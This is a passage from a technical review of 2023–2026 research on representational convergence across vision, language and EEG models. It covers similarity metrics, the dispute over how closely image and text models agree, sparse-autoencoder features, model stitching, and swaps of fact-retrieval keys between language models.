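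Pictures with low dispersion, on which the vision models agreed, also gave much higher similarity between vision models and language models, in some pairings about twice as high as for randomly chosen pictures. When Hosseini and colleagues removed the quarter of the pictures with the highest dispersion, similarity rose for every pairing of the four vision models with 12 language models. When they removed the quarter with the lowest dispersion, similarity fell.

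Dispersion depends partly on the picture, not just on the models chosen. Dispersion computed from three of the four vision models predicted how far the omitted model was from their average, with modest correlations of 0.21 to 0.43. The highest correlation, for CLIP, is the least convincing because the other three models included a further-trained version of CLIP.

The language models received only the captions, so the vision models' agreement on a picture seems to be related to something a caption can convey. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what it is. An obvious candidate is whether the picture shows a single familiar object. If so, a survey that uses many such pictures will find more convergence than one that uses cluttered or ambiguous scenes, even if both test the same models.

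### Models of brain recordings

Most surveys cover images and text, though researchers have also compared scientific models of molecules and materials. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, November 2026) compared 14 models from five families, all trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The study used recordings of six people who had each watched the same 180 minutes of a television comedy, cut them into short windows, and measured similarity with both mKNN and CKA.

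EEG signals change gradually, so windows close together in time look alike. Ordinary shuffling would destroy this pattern and make the chance level too low. The researchers instead shifted one series of windows in time against the other, wrapping the end around to the start. This breaks the match between the two series but keeps each series smooth. They measured a model's capability by how well its representation predicted simple properties of the signal, such as the strength of rhythms in different frequency bands.

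Within each family, models that predicted these properties better were also more similar to models from other families, on both mKNN and CKA. All 78 pairs of models from different families scored above chance on mKNN, and 75 did on CKA. The number of parameters (the weights set during training) did not reliably predict how good a model was. The result supports the idea that models converge as they become more capable, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size.

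The link between capability and similarity may also have a simple cause. Preserving the strength of the brain's rhythms raises a model's score on the capability measure, and it is enough by itself to make two models resemble each other. With only 14 models, six viewers and one set of recordings, it is hard to tell whether the models share anything deeper.

Comparisons of EEG models with vision and language models gave mixed results. In one EEG family, raw overlap with DINOv2 rose with model size, but overlap after time-shifting rose about as fast, so the excess over chance did not consistently increase. EEG models that predicted the signal's properties better had higher CKA with language models, but mKNN showed no consistent trend. Gröger and colleagues had found the reverse for images and text. Waehner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that simple sensory features determine which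 EEG windows are neighbours, while CKA reflects weaker similarities of meaning spread over the whole recording.

### Shared neurons and shared features

Some surveys look for individual parts that recur across models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for neurons that respond to the same things in different vision models. It ran a set of generated images through an image generator and several other vision models and kept pairs of neurons that were each among the other's five closest matches. Some neurons that recurred across all the models responded to edges or faces.

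Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted such neurons in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They required each neuron to be the other's single best match. If the two networks have N neurons on average, the number of shared ones followed a power law:

shared neurons ≈ c × N^α

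The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both kinds of model. With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction is about 60% lower. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend, so the matching procedure did not create it.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to competition among features for neurons. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mixture of several. The most useful features get their own neurons, which recur across networks. The remaining features are mixed in ways that differ between networks. As networks grow, more features get their own neuron, but the number of neurons that respond to mixtures grows faster. The theory also predicts that shared neurons should become more selective as networks grow, which the researchers confirmed.

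Researchers separate the mixtures by training a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired features from different language models by how closely their activity correlated, then tested whether the paired features stood in similar relations to one another within each dictionary. In the middle layers, the similarity was much higher than for random pairings. But the researchers had first removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, which raised the scores considerably. They had also removed pairs that had none of their strongest words in common. The main model pairs were also closely related, such as two sizes of Gemma 2, or Llama 3 and Llama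 3.1.

Another difficulty is that the autoencoders themselves vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. Other types of autoencoder were more stable, but features varied with the seed in all three language models they tested. Two models may therefore be alike even if their dictionaries don't match.

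Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer and predict the next word. The features that change with the seed mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupy a reproducible region of the space.

A more direct approach is to train one dictionary for several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about 1 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same features. The shared dictionary captured on average 80.3% of the variation in the models' vectors, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Most features were active about equally often in all four models, so the dictionary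 had not split into separate features for each model. The features computed from one model could also reconstruct about 75% of the variation in another model's vectors.

Some of this agreement comes from the training, which explicitly rewards one model's features for reconstructing another's vectors. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models. Still, the drop from sharing a dictionary would have been much larger than three percentage points if the models had little in common. This is compatible with the failure of separately trained dictionaries to match, because the same content can be divided into features in more than one way.

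### Comparison with brains

Huh and colleagues also cite similarities between networks and brains, since both have to make sense of the same world. Researchers usually test for this by fitting a linear map from a model's representation to brain activity and checking how well it predicts that activity. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies of language models and concluded that larger models tend to predict better. However, when Lin and colleagues, in one of those studies, compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In vision, Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, with a correlation of 0.74. When people picked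 the odd one out of three objects, the universal half of a model's dimensions correctly predicted 42% of their choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault argues that the differences between networks and brains are now more interesting than the similarities. He points out that vision models explain only about half of the variance in high-level visual neurons, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. Models that classify photographs with more than about 70% accuracy do worse at this than less accurate models, the opposite of what the platonic hypothesis predicts. He also cites Muzellec and Kar, who found it harder to predict a model's units from brain activity than the reverse, apparently because models have dimensions that brains lack. The small number of recorded neurons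 may explain some of this asymmetry. Mineault thinks that networks and brains share a small core of dimensions, to which each network adds many of its own. Measures that give more weight to the largest differences between images mostly reflect the core, so they can make a network look more brain-like than it is.

### Why surveys cannot identify the cause

Existing models differ in many ways at once. A newer model often differs from an older one in architecture, but it also tends to be larger and trained on more data with a different objective. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* acknowledges this problem with its own finding that similarity follows architecture, since architecture and objective are correlated with the data and tasks used in training. Researchers can look for models that differ in only one respect, as Mahner and colleagues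 did, but there are so few that the resulting groups contain only nine or twelve models.

The models available to survey also have too much in common. Nobody has built a capable language model that learned from text unlike anything people write, so a survey cannot separate the effect of shared web pages from that of the world they describe. The study of architectures offers a small hint that the pages matter. Three of its four language models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different on the page. Words on related topics often occur in the same texts, whereas recognising such synonyms depends more on meaning. This evidence is far from conclusive. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train networks themselves and choose what each one learns from.

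## The dispute over how far image and text models agree

Surveys cannot show why networks are alike, and in 2026 researchers also began to disagree about how alike image and text models are. Between February and October, four groups re-examined the evidence of Huh and colleagues, all using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions for at least part of the work. Their measurements mostly agree, but the groups differ on which measurements count as convergence.

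### Shared neighbours, different distances

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models from the three families in the 2024 paper with 17 vision models, including several sizes of DINOv2 and CLIP, which made 204 pairs. The narrowest representation had about a fifth as many neurons as there were pictures, and the widest had eight times as many. At that width, two networks of pure noise would have a CKA of about 0.89, so a rise in raw CKA across these models proves very little. The researchers correlated each similarity score with the capability of the language model, before and after null calibration:

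| Score | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All distances, apart from overall scale | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | All distances | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | Each item's ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities between shared neighbours only | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Calibration roughly halved the correlation for the two scores that depend on the whole arrangement of items and barely changed it for the two that depend on neighbours. Although a correlation of 0.45 is above zero, the researchers saw no systematic rise in calibrated CKA with model size.

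Gröger and colleagues also tested whether nearby items are equally far apart in both networks, using a version of CKA that gives weight almost only to pairs of items close together. After calibration, it showed no similarity. The models therefore agree on "who is near whom", as they put it on their project page, but not on how near. This is the evidence for the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things in his *Categories*.

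The pattern recurred when the researchers compared four sizes of VideoMAE, a model trained on video clips, with the same language models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while mKNN rose with the capability of the language model, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller ones shared few neighbours with any language model, apparently because their representations were too weak.

Gröger and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a refinement of the platonic one. The platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, so evidence for shared neighbours is compatible with both. They claim only that little evidence for growth in overall similarity remains after calibration, not that they have shown the growth has stopped. They also leave open why networks would come to share neighbours without sharing distances.

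Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest a reason. They assume that each input has a few attributes out of a very long list, and that a network represents the input by adding up one direction for each attribute, multiplied by a strength. Good networks detect the same attributes but choose their own directions and strengths. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, the inner product of two inputs is approximately

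⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ ≈ Σₐ m₁ₐ m₂ₐ

where the sum runs over the attributes a that both inputs have, and m₁ₐ and m₂ₐ are the strengths of attribute a in each. Inputs with many attributes in common will then be close together in every good network. A dog and a wolf share fur, a snout and four legs, so they end up near each other whatever the strengths are. How near depends on the strengths, and a network that puts great weight on fur will bring them closer than one that puts more weight on size.

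Bangachev and colleagues also object that Gröger and colleagues explain the effect of width with random vectors, although real representations are not random. A wider network has room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less, which could make wide networks truly more alike. In 30 models, the attribute directions that sparse autoencoders found were closer to perpendicular in the wider models, but the representations themselves were not. Some of the growth of CKA with width may therefore be real. This is no reason to distrust the calibration, because the shuffling uses the actual representations and doesn't assume that they are random. It removes only the similarity that remains when pictures and captions no longer match.

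### What happens in a larger gallery

Koepke and colleagues questioned whether shared nearest neighbours show that the models agree. In a gallery of only 1,024 pictures covering every kind of subject, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, or something only loosely related if there is no other car. A vision model and a language model can then match it to the same neighbour because the gallery contains nothing better for either. A gallery of millions contains closer matches, and these can reasonably differ between the two models. The vision model can match the car to one in the same pose, whatever its make, while the language model can match it to a caption about the same model of car, whatever the angle of the photograph.

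To test this, the researchers kept the 1,024 pictures as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million Wikipedia pictures and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They removed duplicates because these would have made agreement too easy. In the gallery of a million, the nearest neighbours were much closer, with their average cosine similarity to the query rising from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA. But as the gallery grew, the two models agreed far less on which items were nearest. At k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and at k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

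To check whether any two models would agree less in a larger gallery, the researchers ran the same test on pairs of text models and pairs of image models. As the gallery grew to a million, the k = 1 overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Two sizes of the same model can be expected to agree closely, and DINOv2 agreed less with CLIP, which was trained differently. Still, none of these pairs lost more than about half of its overlap, while the overlap between image and text models fell by a factor of about fifty.

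The collapse doesn't seem to come from a poor choice of models, layers or captions. The researchers searched for the best layers again at each gallery size, tried larger models and other families, and had Google's Gemini model write a new description of about 500 words for each of the million Wikipedia pictures. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew. Comparisons of text with video and text with sound, in galleries of up to 100,000 items, gave the same result.

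When k grew with the gallery, image and text models agreed about as well in the large gallery as in the small one. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a 1,024-item gallery, so the equivalent for a million items is 10,000. At that setting, better language models were again more similar to DINOv2, but the trend disappeared with k = 10 and a million items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the 2024 trend concerns broad categories. They regard the "local" similarity that survived null calibration and the "global" similarity that vanished as two measurements of the same coarse overlap, since Gröger and colleagues also used the nearest 1%.

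Their other objection is to pairing each picture with exactly one caption, when each picture fits many captions and vice versa. The researchers used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each real picture and another with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. As they added captions or pictures, mKNN fell, even when they counted any caption or picture from the right set as a match. They treat this drop as a fault of the measure, because it mixes real disagreement with the number of captions per picture.

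### Newer language models

If similarity keeps growing with capability, models released since 2024 should continue the line that Huh and colleagues drew. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases, on the original 1,024 pictures, with DINOv2 as the vision model. They fitted a line to the 2024 models and used R² to measure how well it predicted the similarity of models stronger than the best 2024 model. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than predicting the new models' average similarity every time.

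On four tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. The old line was worse than guessing the average because similarity had levelled off while test scores kept rising. R² was still negative, between −5.11 and −1.34, without the models that had extra training to follow instructions or reason. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion (R² = 0.30), and on predicting Wikipedia text (R² = 0.49), but not when similarity was measured with calibrated CKA or RSA instead of mKNN.

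Whether similarity has levelled off thus depends on what counts as capability. A model can get better at arithmetic without changing how it represents captions, so the break on reasoning tests is not very surprising. HellaSwag is closer to what the 2024 paper measured, but recent models score near its maximum, which leaves little room to see a trend. The vision model may also limit the result. All four sizes of DINOv2 showed the same levelling off, but the study did not test vision and language models that improved together. The short Wikipedia captions are another possible cause, since Herbst and colleagues again found the link between capability and similarity in newer language models when the captions were clean and informative.

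### Measuring against models of the same kind

A similarity of 0.5 between an image model and a text model is hard to interpret without knowing what two image models would score. Koepke and colleagues used this same-modality score as a ceiling. They took photographs from ImageNet, whose labels let them separate broad categories from differences within a category, and had Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words. Calibrated RSA was about 0.95 for two vision models of the same family and about 0.82 for DINOv2 and DINOv3.

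Pairs of image and text models reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. The researchers traced this difference to the directions along which the items vary most. They started with the strongest few directions of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA and added the others one by one. RSA was highest with three directions, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions contained 27% and 31% of the variation in the two models but made up 80% of the weight in CKA. CKA therefore mostly reflects the directions on which the models agree, whereas RSA also counts the rest.

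The weaker directions contain more than noise. Adding them kept bringing each model's ordering of the distances closer to its complete ordering. For pairs of models of the same kind, adding them lowered RSA by at most 0.02. So each kind of model has a consistent fine structure that the other kind doesn't share.

Longer descriptions of the pictures narrowed this gap but did not close it, as the gain in similarity levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Richer captions for the Wikipedia pictures likewise raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 before both levelled off. These gains also weaken the case of Gröger and colleagues, who used only the original short captions. Even two language models from different families agreed less on those captions, with an RSA of 0.75 compared with at least 0.92 on the new ones. But Gemini wrote all the new descriptions, so the plateau may partly reflect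 what it tends to leave out.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly. When they compared distances only among pictures of the same class, image and text models reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, a much larger share than for all pictures together. When they replaced each class by its average, the image–text score was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to vision models, image and text models therefore agreed about as well on details within a class as on the arrangement of the classes. A likely reason is that vision models also agree less within a class, which lowers the ceiling. The gallery experiment remains the stronger evidence that the details differ. The ceilings are also uncertain, because DINOv3 is the successor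 to DINOv2 and less closely related vision models might set a lower one.

### Which items are linked, and by how much

In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* pointed out that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If one rises and the other doesn't, either difference could be the cause. The researchers therefore chose a score that is global but ignores distances, the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items.

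They applied it to 12 language models and 17 vision models, again calibrating over all layers. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both mKNN and tree overlap, and both scores generally rose with model size. If the tree captures global structure, convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods, contrary to the Aristotelian hypothesis.

They then required the shared links to have similar lengths too. After putting the two networks' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link the weight

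w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks and τ sets the tolerance. If a link is 10% longer in one network than in the other, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The scores fell steeply as the tolerance shrank. At τ = 0.1, mKNN kept 39.2% of its original value and tree overlap 34.9%, and at τ = 0.01 they kept only 5.8% and 5.5%.

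Some fall was inevitable, because a smaller τ lowers the weight of every link whose lengths differ at all. The rise with model size also flattened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items belong together, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them. The local and global results differed mainly at the strict settings. At τ = 0.001, all 204 pairs were still above chance for neighbours, but only 85.3% were for trees. At τ = 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% and 40.2%. The results were similar for 143 pairs of video and text models, and for a different definition of distance that accounts for how the data spread around each item.

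The weak point of this argument is its use of tree overlap to measure global agreement. Across the 204 pairs, tree overlap and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers read this as a sign that local and global agreement go together, but such a high correlation may instead mean that the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

### The replies of October 2026

*From Plato to Aristotle* replied to all three studies. It found that links from an item to its nearest neighbour do make up most of each tree (about 84–85%), and about 88% of the links that image and text models shared. Such a link is always in the tree because it is the shortest one from that item.

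This shows that tree overlap is not an independent test of global structure, but the September result still gives some evidence of global agreement. If nearest-neighbour links are 84–85% of each tree and 88% of the shared links, then the remaining links, which bridge clusters, are shared about three quarters as often. The number of shared bridges exceeded chance in 93% of pairs halfway through the networks and in all pairs at the last layer. It is unclear whether this number grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the last layer was positive but could have been due to chance. Image and text models therefore agree on some global links, but there is no good evidence that they are converging on them.

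The reply to Gröger and colleagues is that their threshold follows the largest chance level of any layer pair, which can grow faster with model size than CKA itself. The researchers followed four families of language models and correlated CKA with model size, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Parameters | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
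| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the largest chance level grew at least as fast as raw CKA, and calibration removed most of the trend or reversed it. In Pythia, raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold rose by 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration. When the researchers compared fixed layers, either halfway through or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. The search over layers can therefore make the CKA trend disappear, so its disappearance is weaker evidence against global convergence than it first seemed.

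It is not evidence for global convergence either. The researchers had registered a prediction that the trend in Pythia would disappear too, but it didn't. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, which would fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the highest score also reversed the trend, which the researchers had not expected. The fixed-layer trends also depend on capping extreme neuron outputs. Without the cap, CKA fell as BLOOMZ models got larger. The paper leaves global convergence an open question, which seems right.

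For Koepke and colleagues, the reply is that a larger gallery makes mKNN test finer distinctions, because with k fixed at 10, the nearest neighbours lie closer to the query. In the researchers' test on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the median overlap for image–text model pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the gallery grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each doubling of the gallery cut the overlap by about a third, compared with about 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. When k was the same share of the gallery, k = 10 and k = 100 gave nearly the same scores.

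Koepke and colleagues had already made much the same point about scale, so the two sides disagree less than the reply suggests. The change of scale explains why mKNN falls, but not why it falls so much faster for image–text pairs than for two vision models. The simplest explanation is still that image and text models differ more on fine distinctions. The reply does show that scores from galleries of different sizes are comparable only when k is the same share of each.

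Another of its tests is also evidence that image and text models disagree. If two networks ranked all distances in the same order but stretched them differently, a rising curve would convert one network's distances into the other's. The researchers fitted such curves to 136 image–text pairs. The best curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference than a straight line did. Image and text models therefore differ in the order of their distances as well as in their lengths, so a milder version of the platonic hypothesis, in which only the scale differs, does not describe them.

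The positions are closer than the titles of the papers suggest:

| Study | What it accepts | What it denies or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | Capable models increasingly share neighbours | Finds little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement |
| Koepke and colleagues | Image and text models share broad categories | Denies that they converge on one representation |
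| Bangachev and colleagues | Shared attributes produce shared neighbours | Denies that chance fully explains the effect of width |
| *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* | Models converge on which items are linked, locally and globally | Denies that convergence is only local; finds much less of it in distances |
| *From Plato to Aristotle* | Neighbour overlap keeps its trend with size after calibration | Leaves global convergence open; denies that the other studies settle it |

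### What this means for blind spots

All of these studies accept that image and text models agree on roughly the broad categories. If both kinds of model had learned the same wrong category, comparing them would not reveal it. Comparison is more likely to reveal one model's mistakes in finer distinctions. For example, if two types of car look almost identical but only one has faulty brakes, a vision model might confuse them, while a language model would distinguish them by name. The language model, in turn, might miss that a car is lying on its roof if the caption gives only the make and year. But if the vision model writes the caption, its mistake passes to the language model, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

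Two models of the same kind agree more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models the same descriptions, and the models ordered the pictures within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 even across model families. Part of this agreement comes from reading exactly the same words. But a language model checking another's work usually reads the same words too, so shared blind spots are a greater worry there than between an image model and a text model. None of these studies counted mistakes, however, and two networks with nearly the same representation can still give different answers if their later layers use it differently.

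## Experiments that swap representations between models

Researchers also swap representations between networks, because a similarity score does not show whether a network uses the relations being measured. They take network A's vector for an input, convert it with a simple map, put it in place of network B's own vector and run the rest of B. If the output is still right, B's later layers can work with what A's vector contains, so the shared structure matters to B's computation. However, a swap can also succeed because the map does additional computation as well as converting the vector.

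### Model stitching

In the first such experiments, in 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi found that certain early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Bansal and colleagues developed the method, called model stitching, in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Train networks A and B separately and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer ℓ. Keep A's layers up to ℓ and B's layers after ℓ.
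3. Put a small trainable layer s, the stitch, between them. In image networks it is a linear map that applies the same formula at every position in the image.
4. Train only the stitch, so that the combined network gives the right answers on the training data.
5. Measure the error on test data and subtract B's own error.

The result is the stitching penalty:

penalty = error(B after ℓ ∘ s ∘ A up to ℓ) − error(B)

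The circles mean that each part's output goes into the part on its left. The stitch has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues put the early layers of an untrained network in front of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when they used many untrained layers.

Trained networks did much better. Stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error when two networks differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 when one had been trained with labels and the other without. Early layers from a network with more data, more neurons or longer training improved a weaker network. CKA scores for the same networks were less consistent, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 between networks trained with and without labels. One reason is that a stitch can ignore whatever B does not use. Appending 1,000 random numbers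 to every vector lowers CKA, but the stitch can give them a weight of zero.

Stitching model A's vectors into model B may work even when the reverse does not, because a stitch can discard information but cannot restore it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* therefore counts two representations as equivalent for a task only if stitching works well in both directions.

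Similarity scores and stitching are mathematically related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched network's error from how well the two networks' kernels agree. Similar kernels therefore make a successful swap more likely. Many researchers also inferred similar representations from successful swaps, but this inference turned out to be unreliable.

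### Stitches between networks that encode different things

*Model Stitching* (2023) gave an early warning about these experiments. It found that the output of late layers in one network could be fed into much earlier layers of another with good results, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that each layer would fit only layers at a similar depth. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) then showed that a stitch trained only to get answers right can give the receiving network vectors quite unlike its usual ones, and the network still performs well.

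Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) illustrated the objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, using a different colour for each digit. One model learned to classify by colour and another by shape, and both scored over 98% when colour and digit matched. They then fed the output of the colour model's early layers into the later layers of the shape model. The combined model did better than the shape model alone, whichever layer they joined the two at. By the usual criterion this makes the two models compatible, although the colour model would be useless on black-and-white digits.

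The colour model might have passed on information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether, and the swap still worked. They also replaced the front network with random vectors grouped into one cluster per class. The table gives the accuracy when they joined the networks just before the last layer:

| Front part | Back part | Stitched network | Back model on its own task |
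|---|---|---|---|
| Model of plain colour patches | Model of grey digits | 100% | 99% |
| Clusters of random noise | Model of ImageNet photographs | 100% | 76% |
| Model of ten kinds of photograph | Model of ten kinds of birdsong | 88% | 78% |
| Model of photographs with altered textures | Model of ImageNet photographs | 49% | 76% |

The last row shows that some representations are incompatible. The noise also failed in the earliest layers of the ImageNet model, where accuracy was below 5%.

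Smith and colleagues think that swaps like these work because the front part separates the classes into tight clusters. Simple algebra shows why this could be enough. Suppose there are ten classes, and A's vectors for class i lie close to a centre aᵢ. If none of the ten centres is a weighted sum of the others, then for any ten targets b₁ to b₁₀ there is a linear map with

s(aᵢ) = bᵢ for every i

The stitch can map "red" to the region B uses for 0 or, just as easily, to the one it uses for 1. In a very similar experiment, the researchers stitched a digit model to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers. When they spread out the noise so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

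A successful stitch on a task with few classes therefore shows mainly that A tells the classes apart, not how it does so. A stitch could join two wolf detectors even if one relied on the snow in the background and the other on the animal's shape.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the objection and propose a stricter test. For each training picture, they adjust random pixels until A represents the result almost exactly as it represents the picture. The generated image preserves what A's layers detect and little else. They then train the stitch on these images, using B's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary pictures. If B relies on the same cues as A, it responds similarly to a cat picture and the image generated from it, so the stitch learns a useful map. Otherwise, B's response to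 the generated image is more or less arbitrary and the stitch fails.

They tried this on a model that classified photographs by an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. In the deeper layers, this model scored as very similar to a normal classifier under ordinary stitching. Under the stricter test, the similarity soon fell to chance, while a network that differed from the classifier only in its random seed scored much higher. This largely answers the objection for image classifiers, although Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent standard of functional similarity to check the result against.

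### Plato's Key

Language models can recall facts about thousands of subjects, so they allow a test that tight clusters alone would not be enough to pass. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a blog post from a Stanford research group, reported such a test on 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

A model given the words "The capital of Germany is" will usually continue with "Berlin". Earlier research suggests that the early and middle layers build a vector at the word "Germany" that identifies the subject, and that later layers use this vector to retrieve the answer from the weights. Cheng and colleagues call the vector a key. They took the key for "France" from one model (the donor), converted it, and put it in place of the key for "Germany" in another model (the recipient). They counted the swap as a success if the recipient answered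 "Paris". Only the key comes from the donor, so the recipient has to retrieve that answer from its own weights.

The conversion is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor's key, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, and s is a single number that scales the donor's keys to about the same overall spread as the recipient's. R is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the two sets of keys closest together, as in Procrustes distance. It can be calculated directly, without gradual training.

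The researchers tested 20 pairs of models on 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. They fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers for the swap on a separate set, and tested on subjects used in neither step.

| Key put in place of "Germany" | Median success | Range over the 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own key for "France" | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's key, rotated and scaled | 41% | 34–46% |
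| Best control, such as a random rotation | at most 2.2% | 0.6–2.2% |

The recipient's own key works only 55% of the time, presumably because the words after "Germany" already contain some information about it. That rate is the realistic maximum, and a donor's key reaches about three quarters of it.

The objection to stitching is much weaker here, because Cheng and colleagues fitted the map to match keys rather than to produce right answers, and the map had to work for new subjects. A map between arbitrary clusters would fail on new subjects, because knowing where it sends "Spain" and "Italy" would not help predict where "France" should go.

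Swaps also worked about as well between models from different families. The median success rate was 43% for the nine pairs from the same family and 40% for the eleven pairs from different families. But all 12 models were probably trained on the same encyclopedia articles about capitals and authors, so the result does not distinguish between the shared-structure and shared-training explanations.

A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, so it is a less restrictive map than it sounds. The result is convincing because of the test on new subjects, not because the map is simple. It is also unclear whether the models' spaces differ only by a rotation. Ridge regression, which fits a linear map that can also stretch the space, did significantly worse than the rotation in 11 pairs and better in only one. After the researchers corrected the length of its vectors, it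 did better in four pairs and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 13. Much of the rotation's advantage therefore seems to come from giving the key the right length.

Cheng and colleagues also found that converting a key from A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of converting it directly from A to C, as one would expect if all the models shared one underlying arrangement. Maps that used only the 256 directions along which each model's keys vary most kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, so most of the usable information about subjects fits into a fairly small space. Donor keys also recovered 18% of what the researchers call dark memories, which are facts that the recipient has stored in its weights but that its own key fails to retrieve.

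For each pair of models, the main test used only facts that both recalled correctly. This restriction is reasonable, since a recipient that has never learned the capital of France cannot answer "Paris" whether or not the key transfers. But it also selects for agreement, because it excludes obscure subjects and subjects that one model confuses with other subjects, where the models' keys are most likely to differ. The 41% therefore applies only to knowledge that the two models already share.

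### A study that found less transfer

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first released in August 2026, reports much less success. A small network was trained to convert one model's vector for a question into another model's vector for the same question. For three pairs of models, the converted vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the 19 others in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, whose receiving model, FLAN-T5, has a different design, the result was exactly at chance.

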